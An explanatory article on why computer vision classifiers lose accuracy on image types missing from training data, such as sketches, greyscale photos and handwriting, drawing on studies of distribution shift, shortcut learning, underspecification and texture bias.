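# Why computer vision models fail on kinds of image missing from their training data, and why no general check lists what is missing

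## What makes an image unlike a training set?

Computer vision programs extract information from images. One basic task is image classification, in which a program receives a picture and returns a label such as "dog". Since the early 2010s, the leading classifiers have been neural networks. Developers supply many example images, called the training set, instead of writing the rules by hand. A training procedure uses these images to set the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A network trained mostly on colour photographs can label new colour photographs very accurately and still fail on a pencil drawing, a black-and-white picture or a handwritten page that a person could easily interpret.

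Suppose a company trains an animal recogniser on colour photographs of dogs, cats and horses, all taken outdoors in daylight. Users then upload pencil sketches and black-and-white photographs of the same animals, and images of slips of paper with "dog", "cat" or "horse" handwritten on them.

### Training and testing

An image recogniser receives a photograph as a list of numbers, commonly 150,528 of them (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each). The network combines these with its parameters to compute a score for each label. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct answer, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, repeating this many thousands of times on small batches of images. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes the empirical risk, which is the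 average loss over the training set, from the risk, which is the average loss over everything the source of the images could produce. Training reduces the empirical risk, but developers want a low risk, and they can never collect all of those images.

A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model will work on new photographs, because a program that stored every training photograph with its label would make no errors on that set but would have to guess on anything new. Developers therefore hold some photographs back as a test set. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* shows that if the n test images are a random sample from some population, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most √(0.25/n). With 10,000 images that is half a percentage point, so the measured rate is within one percentage point of the true rate for that population with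 about 95% confidence.

This guarantee is strong, but covers only the population the sample came from. If the animal recogniser scores 97% on 10,000 held-out daylight photographs, its true accuracy on such photographs is very probably between 96% and 98%. The same calculation gives no bound on its accuracy on pencil sketches.

Many different rules can fit the same photographs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In both the training set and the ordinary test set, the moons were smaller than the stars, and the two shapes tended to appear in different places. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. The network in the example learned location. No test on images from the same source could have revealed this, but a test set that broke the link between shape and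 location would have. An animal recogniser could go wrong in the same way if most of the dogs in its training photographs stood on grass.

Dive into Deep Learning gives an anecdote, without figures, about a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same texture. The detector worked very well on test images from the engine but failed in a real car.

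Two sets of images can differ even when people try to collect them from the same source in the same way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They drew pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave annotators the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the loss to a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the new images to the old ones for quality. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 of an original 11.7 points unexplained. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first seemed, but it does show that a small difference in how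 people select photographs can shift measured accuracy by several points, even when the type of image stays the same.

### Distributions and shifts

A distribution is the set of probabilities with which a source produces different images. The animal recogniser's training images came from people photographing animals outdoors by day. That source often produces a dog on a lawn, hardly ever a dog at dusk, and never a pencil drawing of a dog. Let x be an image, y its correct label, and P(x, y) the probability of that pair. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls test data in-distribution if P(x, y) is the same for the training and test sources, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs. Strictly, the term compares two sources, so "an OOD image" is shorthand for an image from a source other than the one behind the training set.

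An image type is a group of images that were made the same way or look similar, such as colour photographs, pencil sketches or scanned handwriting. Research papers usually call this a domain.

The probability P(x, y) combines P(x), which describes what the images look like, and P(y | x), the rule that links an image to its correct label. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and the rule stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs in front of grass that then receives an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog". Pencil sketches and black-and-white photographs of dogs are also examples of covariate shift.

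Semantic shift means that new classes appear. If a user uploads a photograph of a fox, the recogniser can only choose among dog, cat and horse, and all three are wrong. Formal definitions vary. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(y | x), while *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires that the training and test sets share no labels. The two shifts can also occur together, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes.

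| Image given to the recogniser | What differs from the training set | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph of a dog at dusk | Lighting | Covariate |
| Black-and-white photograph of a dog | Colour | Covariate |
| Pencil sketch of a dog | Manner of depiction | Covariate |
| Colour daylight photograph of a fox | Class | Semantic |
| Pencil sketch of a fox | Manner of depiction and class | Both |
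| The handwritten word "dog" | Everything visible, and often the task | Depends on whether the task includes reading |

Covariate shift is the more hopeful case because the rule linking images to labels stays the same. Some assumption about what stays the same is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of every cat being relabelled "dog" overnight and every dog "cat", while the images do not change. No model could detect this switch from the images alone, so none could be robust to it.

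It also matters whether the training set contains a little of the new material or none. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes distinguish domain shift, such as a move from photographs to clip art or paintings, from subpopulation shift, in which the same groups occur in new proportions, such as a move from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs and 10% cats. A standard remedy is to weight each training image by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the new source divided by its probability under the training source. In the dog and cat example, each dog photograph would count 1.8 times and each cat photograph 0.2 times. If the training source never produces sketches, q(x) is zero for every sketch and the ratio is infinite. Weighting cannot help then, because the training set has no sketches to weight, so someone has to collect them.

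### Embeddings and vision-language models

Researchers usually compare images by their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents them, and rarely pixel by pixel. Similar images should have embeddings that lie close together. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) describes how DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabeled images, places dogs closer to one another than to cats, and dog breeds as a group nearer to wolves than to birds. The network learned this arrangement from its own training images, so the distance between two embeddings is one model's estimate of similarity. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that the network may partly or wholly miss differences that are poorly represented in those images.

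Whether sets of images count as different can depend on how we measure the difference. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, mixed images from three large web collections and trained a network to identify which collection each image came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, which suggests that the collections differ substantially. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of that success to image resolution, because the collections hold pictures of different original sizes and resizing leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When they grouped images by DINOv2 embedding, the groups matched the collections little better than chance. Their method deliberately plays down resolution, so the two results are compatible. The collections have similar content but different fine texture, and the texture matters only for models that rely on it.

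A vision-language model learns from images together with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known early example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP has one network that turns an image into an embedding and another that does the same for a text. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, training pulls the embeddings of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the other N² − N combinations apart.

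This permits zero-shot classification, so called because the user supplies no labelled examples of the new task. To build the animal recogniser from CLIP, a user would write "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a horse", compute an embedding for each sentence, and give every uploaded picture the label whose sentence embedding is closest to the picture's. To add foxes, the user would write one more sentence. With this method, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images.

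That convenience makes semantic shift harder to define. If a classifier has three fixed labels and none of them is "fox", a fox is clearly a new class. A model trained on hundreds of millions of captions has no such list, and Lin and colleagues argue that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution becomes ill-defined for these models.

### Greyscale, sketches and handwriting

The three unfamiliar image types in the running example depart from the training photographs in quite different ways. Greyscale conversion uses a short formula to replace each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness value. This removes colour but leaves outlines, fur texture, shadows and background in place. A developer can convert the whole training set in minutes.

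A sketch changes how an animal is depicted, with lines for its edges, little fur or shading, and often blank paper for a background. People differ in which details they keep, so no single formula converts a photograph into all the sketches they might make of it.

Handwriting often changes the task as well. The word "dog" on a slip of paper looks nothing like a dog, so a model has to read the word to connect it to the animal. Whether "dog" is even the correct label depends on what the developers meant the model to do. If they meant it to report animals in view, the correct answer is that there are none. A failure on handwriting can therefore mean that the model cannot read, whereas a failure on sketches means that its ability to recognise objects did not carry over to drawings.

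### Adversarial examples

Unlike the unfamiliar images above, adversarial examples are made deliberately to fool a model. An attacker can take a photograph of a dog, calculate which tiny change to each pixel would push the model most strongly towards a wrong label, and add those changes. One of the attacks tested in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) could change each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range, which a person would hardly notice.

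This too is covariate shift by the formal definition, because the picture changes but the label does not. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists it as such, alongside changes of style. Taori and colleagues instead call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Photographs taken on black-and-white film would be a natural shift, and colour photographs that software has turned grey for a test would be a synthetic one, though neither is adversarial.

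Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts. Models trained to resist adversarial changes were a partial exception, as they gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames, but on average their accuracy on those frames was lower. Training the animal recogniser to resist adversarial changes is therefore no evidence that it can cope with sketches.

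### Predicting failure and listing gaps

To find out whether a model will fail on a given type of image, someone can collect labelled examples of that type and measure the model's accuracy on them. Finding out which types the training set lacks is a different problem, because nobody has yet named the types to test.

Knowing whether a training set contains a kind of image does not settle whether the model can recognise it. A recogniser trained without any sketches might still label them correctly, because their outlines resemble those in photographs. It might also fail on sketches despite having a few hundred in its training set. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that a near-perfect score on a supposedly out-of-distribution (OOD) test is similarly ambiguous, because either the model generalises well or the test images were not really OOD for it. Blur and noise, for instance,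 were new to models trained on ImageNet's curated photographs, but large web collections already contain many blurred and noisy pictures.

Some researchers now merge the two questions. Lin and colleagues describe a shift in OOD research from detecting new categories to detecting failures, which treats an image as OOD if the model misclassifies it and as in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly. This convention is sensible for a safety system that has to hand over to a person when the model fails. But it makes "OOD" mean "misclassified", and a list of misclassified images is not an inventory of what the training set lacks.

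Anyone who can run the animal recogniser can test it on sketches, but checking whether its training set contains sketches requires access to that set. Lin and colleagues note that most mainstream vision-language models are either closed or published as parameters only.

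## How much accuracy is lost on drawings, black-and-white images and handwriting?

Networks trained only on photographs have typically lost more than half of their accuracy on sketches, but only a few percentage points on photographs converted to black and white. Most of the careful measurements date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks trained on ImageNet. They are still useful evidence of how much accuracy is lost when a type of image is missing from training, because ImageNet contains few drawings. Its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", as Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues note in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).

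### Drawings and paintings

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a test set with 50 black-and-white images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the search to black-and-white pictures, and deleted irrelevant results by hand. Where the search found too few images, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled 12.0% of the sketches correctly, compared with the 56.5% that Taori and colleagues measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It labelled one sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, with 74% confidence. Wang and colleagues' own training method, which discourages a network from relying on small patches of an image, raised accuracy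 on the sketches only to 13.1%.

ImageNet-R covers a wider range of styles. The R stands for renditions, which are drawings, paintings, toys, sculptures and other depictions whose texture differs from that of a photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 of them, mainly from Flickr. Paid annotators and then graduate students removed wrongly labelled images. The dataset uses only 200 of ImageNet's classes, partly to avoid classes that are hard to tell apart in a drawing, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. A wrong answer is therefore usually a gross mistake. ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25 million parameters, was right on 92.1% of photographs from these classes and 36.1% of the renditions. ResNet-152, with 60 million parameters, reached 41.3% on the renditions.

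Low scores like these could arise because drawings are harder than photographs for any network, or because the network had no drawings to learn from. DomainNet, a dataset introduced in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018), helps to separate these explanations. It has about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. For five of the styles, the team searched the web for phrases such as "aeroplane painting" and kept only the images that two annotators both accepted. The sixth consists of quick drawings by players of an online game. The team trained ResNet-152 on one style at a time and tested it on all six.

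| Test images | Accuracy after training on photographs | Accuracy after training on the same style as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Clip art | 50.5% | 71.0% |
| Paintings | 49.0% | 68.1% |
| Sketches | 39.9% | 65.2% |
| Infographics | 24.4% | 36.1% |
| Quick game drawings | 6.2% | 69.1% |

The photograph-trained network scored 41 points lower on sketches than on photographs. A network trained on sketches scored 65.2% on them, so about 25 of those points come from the lack of sketches in training. The other 16 come from sketches being harder to classify or from fewer of them being available (204 per category on average, against 508 photographs). For the game drawings, nearly all of the loss comes from the missing training images. Infographics were difficult even for a network trained on them.

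Networks trained on sketches also lose accuracy on photographs. One such network was right on 47.4% of photographs, which is 58% of the accuracy of a network trained on photographs. The loss was similar on sketches, where the photograph-trained network reached 61% of the sketch-trained network's accuracy.

These figures depend on the number of possible answers. Peng and colleagues found that accuracy across styles fell as they raised the number of categories from 20 to 345, so a recogniser that only chooses among dog, cat and horse should lose less accuracy, though it could still lose a lot. In a seven-category test that Wang and colleagues report, AlexNet labelled 54% of sketches correctly after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

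Models lose some accuracy on such tests for reasons other than style. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) describes a version of DomainNet matched to ImageNet's classes. EfficientNet-L2, a large network that had also learned from unlabelled images, had an error rate of 11.6% on ImageNet and 29.2% on the photographs in this version of DomainNet. Differences in how people chose and labelled the pictures may account for much of that increase, and presumably affect the scores on drawings too.

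ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet predate the spread of models trained on web-scale data, and they no longer clearly test such models on an unseen image type. Hendrycks and colleagues saw an early sign of this when extra training on about a billion Instagram pictures cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. For ResNet-50, extra training on a larger version of ImageNet with some 14 million images cut the error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Instagram has many artistic pictures, while ImageNet's collectors tried to keep them out. This suggests that the kind of image added mattered more than the number, although the Instagram set was also far larger and nobody on the team could inspect it.

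### Removing colour and changing exposure

Losing colour reduces accuracy much less. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour photographs in ten classes, and converted the test photographs to greyscale. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 87.7%. Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, lowered it to 62.8%, evidently because the wrong colours misled the network.

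*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three ImageNet-trained networks on colour and greyscale versions of the same photographs. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, and both people and networks chose one of 16 categories. They performed similarly on the greyscale images. Only three people took part in the colour experiment, but the result agrees with the CIFAR-10 test.

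Sketches in ImageNet-Sketch also lack colour, but the loss on them was ten times as large in percentage points. This comparison is rough because the networks and classes differ. Still, missing colour is unlikely to be the main reason models fail on drawings, though it may contribute. *Deep Models Under Domain Shift* (2025) tested five networks of different ages and designs on ImageNet-Sketch. Larger networks adapted better to artificially coloured sketches, while simpler ones relied more on shape. Adding greyscale images to the training set made the networks markedly more robust without reducing their general performance.

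An old black-and-white photograph may also be faded, badly exposed or full of dated-looking objects, and software that only removes colour reproduces none of this. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, tested the effect of exposure by photographing ordinary objects such as cups, ties and keyboards on a table, under two levels of light and with hundreds of combinations of camera settings. Of the 23 image classifiers they tested, only two, both CLIP models, did about as well on these 37,558 pictures as on ImageNet. The others lost between 10% and 50% in accuracy. Most of the loss came from images that were too dark or too bright, since eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy on well-exposed pictures. Dark images caused more errors than bright ones.

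SNAP also reports that the only models to recognise modern phones were CLIP models with no further training on ImageNet. Most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009, so the phones in them are old designs.

### Handwriting

The classic tests of handwriting use single digits. Peng and colleagues worked with five collections:

- MNIST, which contains scanned handwritten digits
- USPS, which contains handwritten digits from American mail
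- MNIST-M, which places MNIST's digits over coloured backgrounds
- SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street
- Synthetic Digits, which a computer generated from printed fonts

A small network was trained on four of the five digit collections and tested on the one left out. It correctly read 92.3% of the digits when that collection was MNIST, 90.7% when it was USPS, 71.5% when it was the photographed house numbers, and 63.7% when it was MNIST-M.

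The high score on MNIST does not show that a network can learn to read handwriting from print, because the four training collections included USPS, which is also handwriting, and MNIST-M, whose digits come from MNIST itself. Researchers call it domain contamination when the training set already contains the image type that the test was supposed to hold back. The house numbers are a cleaner example of an unfamiliar type, because none of the other collections consists of street photographs. Methods for adapting a network to new images did not reliably improve accuracy on the house numbers. One of them lowered it from 71.5% to 67.8%, even though it had access to unlabelled house numbers during training.

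Digit scores don't measure how well current models read handwritten pages. A digit recogniser only has to classify one isolated symbol as one of ten digits. To read a letter or an old register, a model has to find the lines, separate joined characters, and handle unfamiliar spellings and perhaps an unfamiliar script. A vision-language model can also infer a word from its context, which may hide a failure to read it.

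### Effective robustness

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on unfamiliar images too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first, but is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test set.

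They proposed a measure called effective robustness, which compares each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take many models without special robustness training (they used 78) and measure each one's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₁, and on the shifted test set, acc₂.
2. Fit a line that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. Call the prediction β(acc₁). Taori and colleagues first converted each accuracy p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line.
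3. For a model f, subtract the prediction from the measured result: ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Suppose the fitted line for a test set corresponds to halving a model's odds of being right. The first model in the example has 80% ordinary accuracy, or odds of 4 to 1. Halving those odds gives 2 to 1, a predicted accuracy of 66.7%. The model scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points. The second model has 90% ordinary accuracy, or odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, a predicted accuracy of 81.8%. It scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

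A positive value does not guarantee a better model, since a training method can lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the difference in a model's shifted accuracy with and without the method. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed ResNet-50's gap between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but the network made more errors on both kinds of image.

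On most natural shifts, models scored close to what their ordinary accuracy predicted. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has on shifted images beyond that prediction. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell, but effective robustness on a replication of the ImageNet test set did not change. Within the sizes they tried, more photographs of the same kind improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

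The finding that robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to natural ones was based partly on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Among models other than the standard ones, the correlation between average accuracy under corruptions and effective robustness on the ImageNet replication was 0.24. For greyscale conversion, the correlations with seven natural shifts ranged from −0.06 to 0.30, so a developer who finds that a model copes with grey photographs has learned little about how it will cope with other changes.

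Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the general conclusion. They made distorted copies of the training photographs, partly by passing them through image-processing networks with deliberately damaged parameters. Training on these copies raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8%. Methods that helped with artificial blur also helped with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Taori and colleagues then added the new models to their tests and confirmed an effective robustness of 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-R, but found none on the ImageNet replication or on a set of objects in varied scenes.

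The two groups' results are fairly consistent. Distorting training images helps when the new images differ in texture or sharpness, and much less when they differ in content. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network trained on North American shopfronts made errors on 27.2% of new images from the same region and 56.7% of French ones. No distortion method they tried brought the French figure below 55%. Synthetic tests are useful for the changes they imitate, but a good average score on them is weak evidence that a model will do well on an image type nobody has tested.

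### Comparisons with people

People are a natural standard for these tests, but their accuracy also falls when images become hard enough. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human answers on twelve kinds of image change. People were more accurate than the three networks on everything except the minor colour changes, and their lead was especially large on noise, blur and rotation.

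The team then trained networks on distorted images. These networks beat people on the distortion they were trained on but often failed on others. A network trained on pictures with random black and white specks did no better than chance on pictures with a different kind of noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Adding one missing image type to a training set may therefore not improve accuracy on a similar type.

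The gap in accuracy between people and models had mostly closed by 2021. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures repainted in the style of artworks. The best models beat people on most of the sets. Larger training sets, with 14 million to 940 million images, made the biggest difference. People again saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so the models were compared with what people can recognise at a glance. Li and colleagues later gave their 19 participants 2.5 seconds per image.

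Models and people still failed on different images. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two independent viewers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images. Error consistency is (c − e)/(1 − e), where c is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 if the viewers agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. Most models made similar errors, even when their training methods differed greatly, but their errors matched people's much less. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a person for catching the first model's mistakes.

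By 2025, models had not surpassed people on every test. Kotseruba and Tsotsos had 43 people name and count the objects in a set of photographs, and the vision-language models were less accurate than people even on well-exposed pictures.

All these studies selected images that were unusual for a model. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead define how unusual an image is by how hard people find it. They take the average logit of human accuracy on a set of altered images, subtract the average for unaltered images, and divide by the standard deviation for the unaltered ones. They used this score to sort the images in the 2021 data into four groups, from about as easy as normal photographs to so distorted that people could only guess.

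The score puts different distortions on one scale and can be used without knowing what a model was trained on. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the training data lacks a type of image. A clear pencil drawing that anyone would recognise would count as easy, even if the model's training data contained no drawings. Within the two middle groups, vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall, but no model matched people as closely as people matched one another.

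## Why does a model that recognises a photograph miss a drawing of the same thing?

A network that misses drawings has usually learned a rule that works on photographs but depends on something drawings lack, such as fur texture or natural colour. Many rules fit the same training photographs, and training tends to produce those that use reliable and easily extracted cues. Developers can alter the training images to favour other rules, but this mostly helps with the kinds of change they thought to include.

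### Many rules fit the same photographs

Training can leave many models possible, just as two equations with three unknowns usually have infinitely many solutions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out images from the training source. These models can still differ on sketches, because no sketch affected the training loss or the test score.

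D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance choices such as the network's starting parameters. They then tested all 50 models on ordinary photographs, on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and arrangements.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
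|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied about 20 times as much. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted images. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best ordinary test score is therefore choosing more or less at random for pixelated images. On average, two of the models gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

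D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. Accuracy differed more between the models on images from a type of camera missing from the training set than on the standard test set.

Underspecification does not explain the whole loss. Pixelation lowered the ImageNet models' accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, far more than the models differed from one another. Chance differences between runs make it hard to predict how one model will do, but they don't explain why all 50 did badly. All 50 had the same training images, network design and training method, so the shared loss presumably comes from these.

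### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Networks trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields can miss a cow on a beach, and one network described a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Another learned to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image. This gave fairly good predictions because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, but the network did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

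Sometimes a model has to use the shortcut to be as accurate as possible on images from the training source. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the picture, so a model that ignored them would score lower on the training source. In other cases the intended cue is just as good. Most photographs of dogs show enough of the animal's shape to identify it, so a model that used shape might score as well as one that used fur, and the training images don't force a model to use one rather than the other.

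### An example with shape and colour

Suppose the animal recogniser only has to tell dogs from cats, and the two are equally common. In the training photographs nearly all the dogs are brown and nearly all the cats are grey, so coat colour agrees with the label 99% of the time. The network also detects body shape, which agrees with the label 90% of the time. Within each class, errors in one cue are independent of errors in the other.

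The most accurate way to combine such cues is to add up their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)):

- Shape: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20
- Colour: ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60

The model adds a cue's weight if the cue indicates a dog and subtracts it if the cue indicates a cat. It answers "dog" if the total is positive.

| Shape indicates | Colour indicates | Score | Answer |
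|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | +6.8 | Dog |
| Cat | Dog | +2.4 | Dog |
| Dog | Cat | −2.4 | Cat |
| Cat | Cat | −6.8 | Cat |

The model always goes by colour, so its accuracy on the photographs is 99%. No other rule based on these two cues would do better, because when the cues disagree, as they do on 10.8% of the photographs, colour is right 11 times out of 12.

Suppose users upload greyscale pictures. Every animal looks grey, so the colour cue always indicates a cat. The score is either −2.4 or −6.8, and the model answers "cat" every time. Half of the animals are cats, so its accuracy is 50%, although shape alone would have given 90%. The model is also confident in its mistakes. A dog with a clear shape scores −2.4, which means odds of 11 to 1 in favour of "cat", or a probability of 92%.

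The model detects shape as well as before, but it fails because it treats the missing colour as evidence for a cat. If the developer had known that the pictures were greyscale and had set the colour weight to zero, accuracy would have been 90%.

Real networks use many more cues, most of which survive greyscale conversion, so they lose much less accuracy than this. But they can also give most images the same label. When Geirhos and colleagues added strong noise to photographs from 16 categories, ResNet-152 labelled almost all of them "bottle".

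### Reliable cues and easy cues

In the example, each cue's weight depends only on how reliable it is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the weight a neural network gives a cue also depends on how easy the cue is to extract, which they call its availability. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave some information about the correct label. When the circle was much larger than the square, ResNet-18 relied on the circle's colour more than an optimal classifier would, even if the square's colour was more reliable.

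Linear models, which add up weighted inputs as in the dog and cat example, showed little of this bias. Adding one nonlinear layer produced it, and deeper networks showed more of it. Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference mathematically for a simplified two-layer network. They suggest that networks may rely on backgrounds and textures partly because these cover more of the picture than the object's distinctive features do. If so, a network trained on photographs could neglect shape even when shape is the better cue.

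### The dispute over texture

Texture, meaning a repeating surface pattern such as fur or elephant skin, is the best-studied cue that a drawing removes. Networks do badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but this alone doesn't show that they depend on texture, because these images also differ from photographs in other ways.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the CNN AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

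Geirhos and colleagues also showed that small details are enough to do well on ImageNet. A network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and not how they fitted together, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a guide to the label. A network of the same design, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, reached 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures went by shape in 81% of the conflict images, up from 22%, so its design does not prevent it from learning shape.

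Random cropping, a standard training method, may add to the problem. Developers train the model on randomly chosen pieces of each photograph, some as small as 8% of its area. A small crop often cuts off most of an object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 70.7%.

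Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original experiment. They make three objections:

- The texture in the conflict images carried colour and fragments of shape with it.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for the texture answer than for the shape answer.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

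In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Using a 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of the object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took part. The table shows the results as percentages of the original accuracy.

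| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Shape of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. The shuffling results support this conclusion. Shuffling leaves texture intact, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, so texture alone was not enough for it.

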